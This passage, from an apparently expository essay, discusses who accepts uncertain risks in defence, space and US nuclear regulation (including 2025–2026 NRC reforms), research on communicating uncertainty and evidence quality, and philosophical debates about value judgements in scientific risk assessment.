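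An estimated risk of 1 in 20,000 is within the limit for the public, but if the data can't rule out a risk of 1 in 2,000, someone has to decide which figure to compare with the limit.

### Officials who sign for a risk

American defence programmes give this judgement to a particular person. Under MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's 2012 standard for system safety, engineers rate each hazard by its severity and probability. The rating determines how senior the official who accepts it must be. For a hazard that could kill someone, the standard's suggested probabilities work out like this:

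| Chance that it happens during the item's life | Risk level | Who accepts the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The service's acquisition executive |
| Between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000 | Serious | The program executive officer |
| Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | Medium | The program manager |

The program has to document the hazard and what it has done about it. Before anyone accepts a high or serious risk, a representative of the people who will use the equipment must formally concur.

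Under the standard, if developers haven't completed the required analysis and testing for the most safety-critical software, they must record its contribution to the risk as high. The program manager can then pay for the missing work or prepare a case for the acquisition executive, who alone can accept a high risk. This rule is useful because it prevents a junior official from approving the software by assuming that the missing tests would have gone well.

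At NASA, the US space agency, the program manager must formally accept a risk, and engineering and safety authorities who don't report to the manager must concur. If the risk is to human life, the people taking it, or someone who speaks for them, must also consent. This gives astronauts a say that people living near a reactor don't have. Staff who think the evidence is too weak can lodge a formal dissent and take it up to the agency's head.

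### A benefit of 10 and a loss of 10,000

A signature makes it clear whom to hold responsible, but the official still has to weigh the doubt against what the project is for. Suppose that going ahead with a plan brings a benefit of 10, whether or not it later fails, and that failure causes a loss of 10,000. Reviewers are 90% sure that the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000, but think there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The expected loss is:

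0.9 × (10,000/10,000) + 0.1 × (10,000/100) = 0.9 + 10 = 10.9

Going ahead loses 0.9 on average. Nearly all the expected loss comes from the possibility that the reviewers think unlikely. An official told only that the chance of failure was "probably 1 in 10,000" would expect to gain 9 and would approve the plan.

If the benefit is 20, the plan gains 9.1 on the same evidence. With a benefit of 10, the official needs about 91% confidence in the lower failure rate to break even, slightly more than the reviewers' 90%. With a benefit of 20, about 81% is enough. The reviewers therefore can't judge whether their evidence is good enough unless someone tells them the plan's benefit.

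Better evidence also has value. Suppose the benefit is 10, and a test costing 1 would show for certain which failure rate is right. If the test shows the lower rate, which has a 90% chance, the official goes ahead and gains 9. If it shows the higher rate, the official cancels the plan and loses only the cost of the test. The average gain is 8.1, or 7.1 after paying for the test. The test makes a plan that wasn't worth approving worthwhile, without any change to its design.

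Real tests are less reliable. If a system with the higher failure rate would pass the test half the time, the plan with the test is worth only 2.6. A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. If the benefit were 150, the plan would be worthwhile at either failure rate, so even a perfect test would waste money.

The calculation treats a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000 as equally bad. It also doesn't account for cases where one group gets the benefit and another suffers the loss. A regulator might reasonably give extra weight to the loss for either reason. The British test of gross disproportion similarly requires employers to spend more on safety than the arithmetic alone would justify.

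### Building first and deciding later

The most useful evidence often comes only from building or running the system. A trial can provide this evidence if any failures would do little damage. In 300 trial uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 95% if the true failure rate is 1 in 100, but only about 3% if it is 1 in 10,000.

American reactor law allowed for such learning by requiring a permit to build a reactor and later a licence to operate it. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961). In 1956 a company applied to build a breeder reactor, which makes more fuel than it uses, on Lake Erie about 35 miles from Detroit. A committee of safety advisers was at best noncommittal about whether the reactor would be safe to run. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued a provisional construction permit anyway,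 and three labour unions challenged it.

Under the commission's regulations, an applicant could leave out some technical information if it identified the gap, gave the reason and estimated when the data would be available. The commission needed reasonable assurance that a reactor of the "general type" could be safe at that site. It said it would require a higher degree of assurance before allowing the reactor to operate, so "reasonable assurance" required different amounts of evidence at different stages.

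The Supreme Court upheld the permit. Justice Brennan wrote that the company was building at its own risk and might never get a licence. The commission would have no authority to consider the money already spent. Even with a licence, the company would have to increase the reactor's power in steps, with a public hearing at each one.

Justices Douglas and Black dissented. Douglas pointed to the commission's finding that it had "not been positively established" that the reactor could run without a credible possibility of a significant radioactive release. The commission was reasonably assured only that research would establish "whether or not" the reactor could do so, which is much weaker than assurance that the answer would be favourable. Douglas argued that once millions had been invested, the momentum would be on the applicant's side, and no agency would want to be responsible for a "white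 elephant".

This momentum can affect even firm, rational officials. Suppose the benefit of 10 in the earlier example is what remains after spending 40 to build a plant worth 50. Before construction, the expected loss of 10.9 exceeds the benefit by 0.9. After construction, the 40 is spent whether or not the plant operates, so operating it brings 50 against the same expected loss, a net gain of 39.1. An official who counts benefits would therefore refuse the plant before construction and approve it afterwards on the same evidence. Refusal after construction would be justified only if new evidence raised the probability of the higher failure rate from 10% to about 50%.

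American law guards against this by keeping cost out of the basic safety decision. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the NRC may not consider economic cost when it decides what adequate protection requires. *Unresolved Safety Issues* quotes a 1979 ruling in which the same court accepted that inertia might have "practical force in some instances" but refused to presume that officials would give in and neglect their duty.

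Individual cases don't settle how strong the momentum is. The Environmental Law Reporter (1976) describes a plant where excavation uncovered a geological fault after construction had started. The regulators required no change to the design, and the court agreed. Because the fault was inactive, this may have been the right decision rather than a result of momentum. In January 1984 an NRC licensing board refused to license the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because of doubts about the quality of the work. The refusal led to more checking, but after an appeal and further hearings the board approved the plant later that year, and it opened.

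The Lake Erie reactor got its operating licence too. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted. The reactor was running well below full power, and nobody was hurt. Raising the power gradually had limited the harm a mistake could do, which is a strong argument for proceeding in stages.

Monitoring and reversibility help less when harm develops slowly. The NRC's rules for Yucca Mountain require the department to keep the waste retrievable for up to 50 years after it starts filling the tunnels. In that time, instruments could show whether the tunnels were as hot and damp as the models predicted, but not what condition the packages would be in after 1,000 years. If the department found a problem in the fortieth year, someone would have to pay to remove the waste and find another place for it.

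### Changes to American nuclear review in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). In it, he accuses the NRC of trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks without proper regard for the downsides of such caution. The NRC must now consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, health and the environment. In the worked example, this is like raising the benefit from 10 to 20, which makes the same doubt easier to accept. But the order can't repeal the requirement of adequate protection, and it applies only as far as the law allows.

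The order also calls for the NRC to meet strict thresholds before demanding design changes after construction has begun. This would give builders more certainty but make it harder to act on what engineers learn during construction.

Another order gave the Department of Energy a larger part in approving reactors. Its pilot programme aimed to have at least three experimental reactors running by 4 July 2026. NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026) explains that the NRC has historically regulated commercial reactors, but the programme extended the department's authority to more experimental commercial designs, including some outside its laboratories. The department is therefore both promoting these reactors and deciding whether they are safe enough. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly to end that kind of conflict of interest.

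Department officials rewrote the safety rules for the programme and shared them with the companies before the public knew they existed. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) found that they had cut more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the original. Page counts are a poor measure of safety, but some changes were substantial, such as raising the radiation dose a worker could receive before the department had to open an accident investigation. The department said it had removed unnecessary regulation without jeopardising safety. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump had fired, objected particularly to the secrecy.

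In February 2026 the department also excluded advanced reactors from environmental reviews that had typically included a public assessment of what an accident could do, citing the designs' inherent safety features. NPR's *The Trump Administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026) quotes Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, who thought the exclusion appropriate for some of the reactors. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, replied that the designs had existed mainly on paper. His point is strong because a public accident assessment would have let outsiders examine the claim of inherent safety.

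A company that wants to sell such a reactor commercially will still need the NRC's approval. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC not to revisit risks that the Department of Energy or the military had already addressed. When the NRC proposed a rule to carry this out, its chairman, Ho Nieh, promised that the agency would "make and own its decisions", according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposed rule for licensing reactors authorized by DOE, DOD* (2026). The NRC's final rule of October 2026 lets applicants rely on an earlier authorisation, but they must show how it satisfies the NRC's requirements and address any differences in design, site or safety assumptions.

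The NRC still formally decides how much uncertainty to accept. According to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, the agency says it has delegated nothing and will review every application independently. How closely it re-examines the earlier work will depend partly on its staff, and Bradley Crowell, one of its commissioners, told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people.

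The NRC's proposal on radiation limits shows that officials can change what they accept without changing their view of the science. The executive order called the linear model, under which any dose carries some risk, scientifically unsound. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* reports that in July 2026 the NRC nevertheless reaffirmed the model and found that the evidence did not support a threshold below which radiation is categorically safe. But the agency proposed dropping the requirement that plants keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" and managing doses according to risk and circumstances instead.

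Like the British duty, the requirement obliges a plant already within the dose limit to reduce doses further if it reasonably can. Nieh said the change would make the rules clearer without lowering safety standards. Lyman welcomed the NRC's position on the science but said the proposal would allow higher exposures "just to save the nuclear industry money" (*US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation*, The Daily Record, 2026). If the linear model is right, any extra dose means some extra cancer, and the NRC would be accepting that in return for lower costs and clearer rules.

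Other proposals would change how pessimistic an analysis has to be. Small reactors could qualify for faster licensing if an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem (1,000 millirems). National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* explains that applicants could calculate this dose from a deliberately severe hypothetical accident or from the worst "credible" one, leaving out assumptions that are physically unrealistic or too conservative. The second method may well be more accurate, but it also lets applicants choose how much conservatism to use, and the NRC would have to check carefully that an accident they left out really was not credible. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes a separate proposal that would bring a similar emphasis on what the NRC calls "credible, risk-significant scenarios"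 to reactor licensing more widely.

Outside scrutiny is also becoming narrower or faster. Executive Order 14300 cut the NRC's committee of safety advisers, which had been noncommittal about the Lake Erie reactor, to the legal minimum and directed it to concentrate on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". A rule published in November 2026 sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* notes that the NRC dropped a plan to restrict representation by non-lawyers but ended the requirement for its staff to compile a hearing file.

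The order gives the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and lets it stop the clock only for the applicant's failures, such as not supplying data. If the reviewers themselves need longer to understand a new design, the NRC will have to refuse the licence or accept more uncertainty.

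## Reporting both judgements to the people who decide

Officials who accept a risk usually depend on a report written by others, and few can check the calculations behind it. They need to know how strong the evidence is without mistaking its grade for advice on what to do. Researchers have found, mostly in tests with members of the public, that people often misread statements about the strength of evidence.

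### What the report has to contain

A report should start with the claim, worded so that everyone understands it the same way. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) gives the example of an IPCC sentence that called a "large abrupt transition" in ocean circulation this century "very unlikely". Two readers might disagree about it because they attach different probabilities to "very unlikely" or have different ideas of what counts as large and abrupt. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* similarly calls for a definition of "unacceptable risk", such as a stated probability of losing more than a stated sum. If reviewers choose those figures themselves, they have made part of the decision.

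The report should next give the estimate of the risk and, separately, the grade of the evidence for it, so that nobody mistakes weak evidence for a high risk. It should then name the doubts that could change the conclusion. Budescu and colleagues want authors to explain the source of each doubt, such as too few data, unreliable measurements or a poorly understood process, and how far research could reduce it. An official also needs to know roughly how much time and money the research would take.

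The reviewers should state what they did not judge, or readers may take their silence for approval. The Yucca Mountain board stated this in its 2002 letter, but people still quoted the letter selectively. It is therefore safer to put the most important limit in the same sentence as the grade.

### Words with numbers beside them

Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability words on 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community. The participants read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and estimated the probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. A second could look up the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term, and one of these groups saw narrower ranges than the IPCC's.

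The table helped only a little. For the four main terms, 6% of people's ranges lay wholly within the IPCC's without the table, compared with 14% when they could consult it. Putting numbers in the sentence worked better, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%.

Most of the errors were towards the middle of the scale. A quarter of participants read "very likely", which should mean at least 90%, as less than 70%. The median reading of "very unlikely", which should mean at most 10%, was 33% without numbers and 17% with them. Some of this confusion may come from the sentences themselves, because the researchers had reworded four of them to get enough examples. Participants had to work out, for instance, what it meant for heat waves to be "very unlikely" not to become more frequent.

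A much larger study found the same pattern in 25 samples and 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) gives the share of estimates that matched the IPCC's definitions. Both groups in the table below saw the probability words, but only one saw a range beside each word.

| Term | Definitions in a separate table | Range beside the word |
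|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Even with "greater than 90%" printed beside "very likely", 63% of the estimates were outside that range. Some people may have given their own opinion instead of what they thought the authors meant. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, one of the researchers thought that people's opinions affected their interpretations, although the 2009 experiment had found no consistent link with attitudes to climate change.

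Budescu also suggests changing the definitions to fit ordinary usage. When he and other researchers rescored Australian and British answers against ranges based on how Americans use the words, agreement rose from 26% to about 40%. But "very likely" would then cover lower probabilities, so an official would learn less from it about a finding that is 95% certain.

Authors can also use the width of a range to show how precise their evidence is. In the 2009 experiment, people who saw the narrower ranges gave narrower ones themselves, on average 11 percentage points wide for "very likely" instead of 23. But a range can't easily express the possibility that the whole model is wrong, so the report still needs a grade and an explanation.

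### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Experts sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear that readers will trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether this happens in four online experiments with 4,249 participants (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first, people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw it with a range, and others read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

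The researchers measured the effects with *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. A d of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. Across the four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by a d of 0.15, and the verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the number, but the verbal statement lowered that trust by 0.21.

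This comparison is slightly unfair as a test of verbal uncertainty. The range around the unemployment figure was about 5% either way, but "somewhat higher or lower" set no limit, so readers had reason to imagine a larger error. It is also reasonable to trust an uncertain number slightly less. Losing trust in honest statisticians would be more worrying, but giving ranges didn't cause that loss.

Adding only the word "estimated" did not make people see a number as more uncertain, so it is a poor way to warn them. Halving or doubling the width of the range also made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed, probably because readers couldn't tell whether a range was wide for that kind of figure. Report writers can help by stating whether the decision would be different at the two ends of the range.

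Van der Bles and colleagues then tried a range in a real BBC News article, which gave the unemployment rate as 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%). Among 1,531 readers who answered questions, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain (d = 0.19), but they did not trust it or the statisticians significantly less. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results for COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 participants. In that study, a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in its source.

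According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25% and 49% of participants in some earlier studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty. These studies concerned public information, so a director with a project to defend may respond differently.

### Telling readers that the evidence is weak

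A range usually reflects doubt about a number, while a grade rates the quality of the work behind it. Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception*, tested grades in two experiments with American adults. Everyone saw a graphic in which eye protection reduced the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission from 16% to 5.5%. In the first experiment, with 949 people, the graphic also graded the quality or certainty of the evidence as high or low. In the second, with 1,191 people, some saw no grade.

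In the second experiment, average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.68 with a high grade, 4.48 with no grade and 4.07 with a low grade. The low grade reduced trust compared with no grade (d = 0.25), but the difference between the high grade and no grade was not statistically significant. If reviewers leave out a poor grade, readers may therefore respond much as if the evidence were good.

The low grade also made people think that eye protection was less effective (d = 0.19 compared with no grade). That is sensible if they already doubted that it worked and now had less reason to change their minds. But some may have confused weak evidence for an effect with evidence that the effect is weak, the kind of confusion that followed the Yucca Mountain grade. In the first experiment, people who saw the low grade were less inclined to wear eye protection than those who saw the high one (d = 0.18),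 but the second experiment found no significant effect on intentions to wear it.

How reviewers phrase the grade may matter too. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty* (Holst, Woloshin and colleagues, 2025) reports parallel trials in the United States and Norway that used summaries of a study on whether wearing glasses prevents COVID-19. Each summary described the overall uncertainty in plain language, in GRADE's standard wording or not at all. The researchers analysed answers from 543 Americans and 452 Norwegians.

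| Description of the uncertainty | Americans who understood how uncertain the benefit was | Norwegians who did |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language | 37% | 53% |
| GRADE wording | 33% | 42% |
| None | 21% | 42% |

Plain language also roughly doubled the odds of people recognising that too little was known to be sure about the effects. GRADE's wording raised those odds by about a third, but the result was also consistent with no improvement. Holst and colleagues conclude that only plain language helped. But the ranges of uncertainty for the two overlap a good deal, so the evidence that plain language works better than GRADE's wording is weaker than the evidence that it works better than saying nothing.

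Some summaries also included a margin of error. Between 21% and 36% of the people who saw one understood how imprecise the result was, compared with 4% or fewer of those who didn't. Most readers who saw the margin still got this wrong, so a report shouldn't rely on it alone to convey imprecision.

### Showing confidence in a picture

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends using a diagram to show executives the level of confidence, with words and numbers to clarify it. The diagram would show at least the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. In the cyber example, the calculated confidence is low, and the researchers expect this would prompt an executive to ask questions.

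Separate ratings could help an executive see where a case is weak. They could also encourage the executive to average them, even though good evidence can't make up for a faulty argument. The researchers report no tests of either effect, but they say such pictures need formal evaluation, including randomised trials run without the designers' involvement.

Evidence on other graphics is not especially encouraging. Removing the rows of small human figures from Schneider and colleagues' graphic made no significant difference to trust, perceived effectiveness or how well people said they understood it. But the rows were a poor example, because a production error had cut off a column and the 5.5% risk appeared as 2.75 figures out of 50. In small focus groups described in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a graph with a confidence interval confused less-educated women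 and lowered their trust, while more-educated women were more accepting of it. Until someone tests the four-part diagram on executives, it seems wise to use it alongside a written explanation.

The 2025 study also recommends stating the chance of harm instead of the chance of avoiding it, since people can be more willing to take a drug with a "90% chance of no side-effects" than one with a 10% chance of side-effects. Stating the chance of harm may also push readers towards caution. A report could give both figures and let the decision-maker decide how cautious to be.

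### Recording what the decision-maker understands

A clear report is of little use if the person who signs the decision hasn't understood it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that a polished safety case no longer shows that anyone has understood it, because developers are working faster and AI systems can now produce coherent documents that nobody has thought through. In August they proposed that each decision-maker write a *Personal Understanding Statement*, arguing that they know enough to make this particular decision.

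The statement must cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the purpose of the decision and the consequences of getting it wrong, and why this is the right decision to be considering. For each, decision-makers state what they can personally explain and defend and what they take on trust, and they must give reasons for that trust. They also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must learn more, find good grounds to rely on someone else, or not make the decision.

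Barrett and colleagues tried the method in a 12-week role-play, with a team of four and an imaginary company called RobotCorp. Its chief executive wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work beside people. One participant didn't understand the AI model's internal design but judged that only its results mattered to the decision. Another had only read about the claimed performance of the safety controls, which did matter to the decision. The exercise exposed enough problems that the team stopped considering whether to use the agent and considered whether to invest in more controls and evidence instead.

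The team also devised tests of whether decision-makers can reason about a case, explain it, predict the effect of changes, challenge it and revise it. In one, an expert plants errors in an analysis and the decision-maker must find them. In another, the decision-maker predicts which safety claims would weaken if, for example, the human overseers could check only half as much. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet taken these tests, so it is unclear whether they are practical or whether they distinguish understanding from memory of the document.

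Barrett and colleagues also leave open how a chief executive could justify trusting a whole chain of people, such as a technology chief who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. The experts marking the tests might work for the person being tested. Two directors could pass every test and still disagree about whether to go ahead, so the statement can't replace an explanation of why the remaining doubt is acceptable.

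### A model report

This report is about an invented valve that switches a hospital ward to reserve oxygen when the main supply fails. The first six sentences come from the reviewers and the last four from the hospital's director.

| Sentence | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "The maker claims that the valve will switch Ward 6 to reserve oxygen within five seconds, failing no more than 1 time in 1,000." | The claim, precise enough to test. |
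| "It passed 3,000 tests in quick succession, but only 60 after standing unused for six months, and those 60 can rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 20." | The estimate, including how high the risk could be in the conditions that matter. |
| "We grade the evidence for the claim as weak, because the valve on the ward will stand unused for months, but we have no evidence that it sticks." | Technical confidence. The last clause makes it harder to quote the grade as a prediction of failure. |
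| "Our main doubt is whether the rubber seal stiffens when it doesn't move, in which case the claim is probably false." | A defeater that could change the conclusion. |
| "If 300 more valves all worked after six months' disuse, we could rule out failure rates above about 1 in 100, at a cost of seven months and £90,000." | What would reduce the doubt, and the price. |
| "We did not judge whether the hospital should use the valve before then." | The limit of the review. |
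| "The main supply fails about twice a year, so even if the valve failed 1 time in 20, we would expect one failed switch in ten years." | The size of the risk on this ward, worked out from the reviewers' upper limit. |
| "I approve the valve for eight months while the maker does the further tests, provided that a nurse who can switch the supply by hand is always on the ward." | The decision and its condition. |
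| "I accept the remaining doubt because patients here can safely go without oxygen for the minute this takes, and because the old valve failed last year." | Acceptability of uncertainty, which depends on the stakes and the alternative. |
| "I can explain the test results, I rely on our engineer's inspection of the hand switch, and I don't know how the seal ages, which doesn't affect my decision while a nurse can take over." | What the director understands, takes on trust and does not grasp. |

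The reviewers could send the same six sentences to an intensive-care unit, changing only the ward's name. Its director might refuse the valve because patients there can't go a minute without oxygen.

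## Value judgements inside the technical assessment

In the invented oxygen-valve report, the reviewers left the decision to the hospital's director, but they had already made choices that could affect it. For example, they used a 95% bound to conclude that 60 clean tests ruled out failure rates above about 1 in 20. An 80% bound would have given 1 in 38, and a 99% bound 1 in 14. The test results don't determine which bound to use. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether experts can avoid such choices. If they can't, agencies can't fully separate the experts' judgement of the evidence from the officials' judgement of how much doubt is acceptable.

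### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

The American philosopher Richard Rudner thought the choices were unavoidable. His paper *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues in four steps:

1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
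4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be, which is an ethical question.

Rudner observed that we want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Suppose passing a bad batch causes a loss L, rejecting a good one causes a loss G, and the batch has a probability p of being good. The expected loss is (1 − p) × L from passing the batch and p × G from rejecting it, so passing is better when p is greater than L/(L + G). This threshold is 80% if passing bad buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, and 99.9% if passing a poisonous drug is 999 times as bad as discarding a good one.

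Rudner's fourth step is convincing when accepting a hypothesis means acting on it, for instance by shipping the drug. His first step is easier to dispute. Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. Jeffrey also pointed out that one finding may serve several purposes. Evidence that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus might be good enough for treating animals but not children, so no single standard of acceptance would suit both. European food-safety assessors work largely as Jeffrey proposed when they give a probability and officials say how much certainty they need.

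Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 90%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. Giving a probability for that second hypothesis only leads to a third. This regress is logically unconvincing, because someone can be 90% confident that it will rain without first accepting a theory about their own confidence. But publishing a figure of 90% involves a decision to stop investigating, although another month's work might have changed the figure to 80% or 95%. Whether the extra month is worthwhile depends on what is at stake. Under Jeffrey's proposal, the assessor no longer gives the final verdict, but somebody still has to decide when to stop investigating.

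### Counting tumours in rats

In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas argued that scientists face *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence, long before they reach a final hypothesis. In one of her examples, pathologists examined liver slides from a rat experiment on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, three times between 1978 and 1990 and disagreed about which slides showed tumours. Counting a doubtful slide as a tumour may exaggerate the danger, while leaving it out may understate it.

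Researchers also have to choose a statistical test. They usually start by assuming that a substance has no effect, then look for evidence that it does. As the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996) points out, this puts a heavier burden of proof on people who want to restrict a hazardous activity than on those who want to pursue it.

Assessors also need a model of what happens at low doses. If cancer risk is proportional to dose, the existing data placed one dioxin among the most carcinogenic of all chemicals, but under an alternative hypothesis it could be much less dangerous. The EPA spent $6 million on a reassessment in 1994 without settling the matter.

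Jeffrey could answer that pathologists should give a probability for each slide and analysts should include all these probabilities in their calculations. That might work for a few slides, but a large study involves hundreds of such choices, too many to leave them all unresolved. Douglas is therefore right that the probability an official receives will usually depend on earlier choices about which errors to risk. Those choices need not depend on each scientist's own values, however. A regulator could publish a rule that doubtful slides count as tumours, and pathologists with quite different values could follow it. Douglas allows scientists to consider how bad a mistake would be when deciding how much evidence to demand, but not to treat their wish that a chemical is harmless as evidence that it is.

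Gregor Betz's *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013) suggests that scientists can keep their advice value-free by hedging their findings until they are beyond reasonable doubt. A toxicologist might replace "this dose is safe" with "this dose would cause three cancers per million people if the risk is proportional to the dose, and none if the dose is below a threshold for harm." Scientists can be almost certain of a statement like this even when they don't know which model is right, so they needn't weigh the consequences of a mistake.

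Betz's method works well when the result depends on one or two known assumptions, but someone still has to choose which possibilities to include. The National Research Council reported that estimates of how strongly saccharin causes cancer could differ by a factor of 10 billion, but only if analysts included models that scientists generally considered biologically implausible. A report that covers every model would be useless to an official, and leaving some out requires a judgement about which are plausible enough. The method reduces the number of value judgements a scientist has to make but probably doesn't eliminate them.

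### Safety margins inside an estimate

Engineers often make pessimistic assumptions on purpose. The resulting estimate combines a prediction with a decision about how cautious to be, and a reader who sees only the number can't tell them apart. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide by representatives of British nuclear operators, shows how such assumptions compound. Suppose analysts calculate a worker's radiation dose from the amount of radioactive material, the fraction that escapes and the fraction that filters remove. If they make each of the three assumptions ten times worse than the best estimate, the calculated dose will be 1,000 times the best estimate.

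The analysts may not realise how cautious the result is. Suppose each of the three quantities has a 5% chance of being worse than its pessimistic value, and their uncertainties are independent and follow the lognormal distribution, a skewed curve common in risk assessment. The true dose then has only about a 0.2% chance of exceeding the calculated one. If the analysts wanted a 5% chance of underestimating the dose, they would have made that chance more than twenty times smaller than they intended, without anyone having decided that the extra caution was worthwhile.

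A figure labelled a "best estimate" can still include a safety margin. One British operator routinely calculated both worst-case and best-estimate doses, and for doses from material inside the body, the worst case was about 200 times the best estimate. When the operator reviewed the assumptions, it found so many pessimistic ones in the "best estimate" that it considered that figure appropriately conservative by itself. An official comparing the two could easily have mistaken the lower figure for a neutral prediction.

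Too much caution can also do harm. In another case in the guide, a company installed a radiation-triggered lock to keep workers away from nuclear fuel. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened because the radiation was too weak to trigger the lock. The lock mainly wasted money, but exaggerating the risk of an accident can also lead to more frequent inspections of safety equipment, which may expose maintenance workers to radiation.

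Officials can't correct for this by assuming that every estimate is far too high. The National Research Council described two studies that reached opposite conclusions about the EPA's caution. For butadiene, an industrial chemical, the EPA had put the risk to the most exposed person at about 1 in 10, while a "reasonable worst-case" calculation gave about 1 in 670. But the comparison relied on incompatible models, so it couldn't show how cautious the EPA's figure was. For a coal-fired power station, the EPA's estimate was at only the 83rd percentile of the uncertainty range. An estimate at the 95th percentile, a common standard of caution, would have been 2.5 times as high.

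A risk estimate would still not be neutral if all the pessimism were removed. Suppose a risk is 1 in 100,000, give or take a factor of 100, and the true value is equally likely to be at either end of the range. The average risk is then about 1 in 2,000, because nearly all of it comes from the high end. An official who wants to know the expected number of deaths needs the average, but reviewers could just as easily report the middle of the range, which is 50 times lower, as the best estimate.

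### Results near a cut-off

Small choices matter most when a result is close to a threshold. British nuclear analysts may have to apply a stricter analysis if an accident could give a worker a dose of 20 millisieverts (mSv) or more. Safety Case Forum discusses a set of 10,000 consignments of radioactive waste, most only slightly radioactive and a few much more so. The analyst has to decide which level of radioactivity to use in the calculation. The guide gives example doses of 19 and 160 mSv, and the other two doses in the table follow if the dose is proportional to the radioactivity.

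| Consignment used in the calculation | Radioactivity (gigabecquerels) | Calculated dose (mSv) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| Higher than 90% of the others | 2.0 | 11 |
| Higher than 99% of the others | 3.4 | 19 |
| Highest so far | 29 | 160 |

All four rows use the same data, but only the last exceeds the limit. Companies have used both the 90% and the 99% level. The guide suggests treating the most radioactive 1% as a separate case, perhaps with an extra safety measure. This is sensible because it neither ignores the worst consignments nor treats all 10,000 as equally dangerous.

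Its advice on results close to the limit is more questionable. It says analysts who calculate a dose of 20 to 40 mSv should usually look hard for excessive pessimism to remove, as long as enough remains to cover the uncertainty. It says they should accept a dose of 19 mSv if the calculation already includes considerable pessimism. Each correction may be justified, but if analysts look for excess caution mainly in results above the limit, they will move more results below it than above it. They also know which answer would make their work easier. The check would be fairer if they looked just as hard for optimistic assumptions in results of 15 to 20 mSv.

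Verbal grades create the same difficulty. Climate scientists who put the probability of a finding at 85% to 95% could call it "likely" or "very likely". If they worry that governments will do too little, they may prefer the stronger term. They can avoid the choice by reporting the range, as Jeffrey would advise. Reviewers deciding between "weak" and "moderate", like the Yucca Mountain board, usually have no such range to report, so readers have to rely on the reasons the reviewers give.

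### An accident that nobody analysed

Experts can also affect a decision through the questions they investigate. Fraser (1990), in *Uncertainty, Reassurance and Nuclear Safety*, gives an example from Ontario, where he coordinated the scientific work of a government review of reactor safety after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

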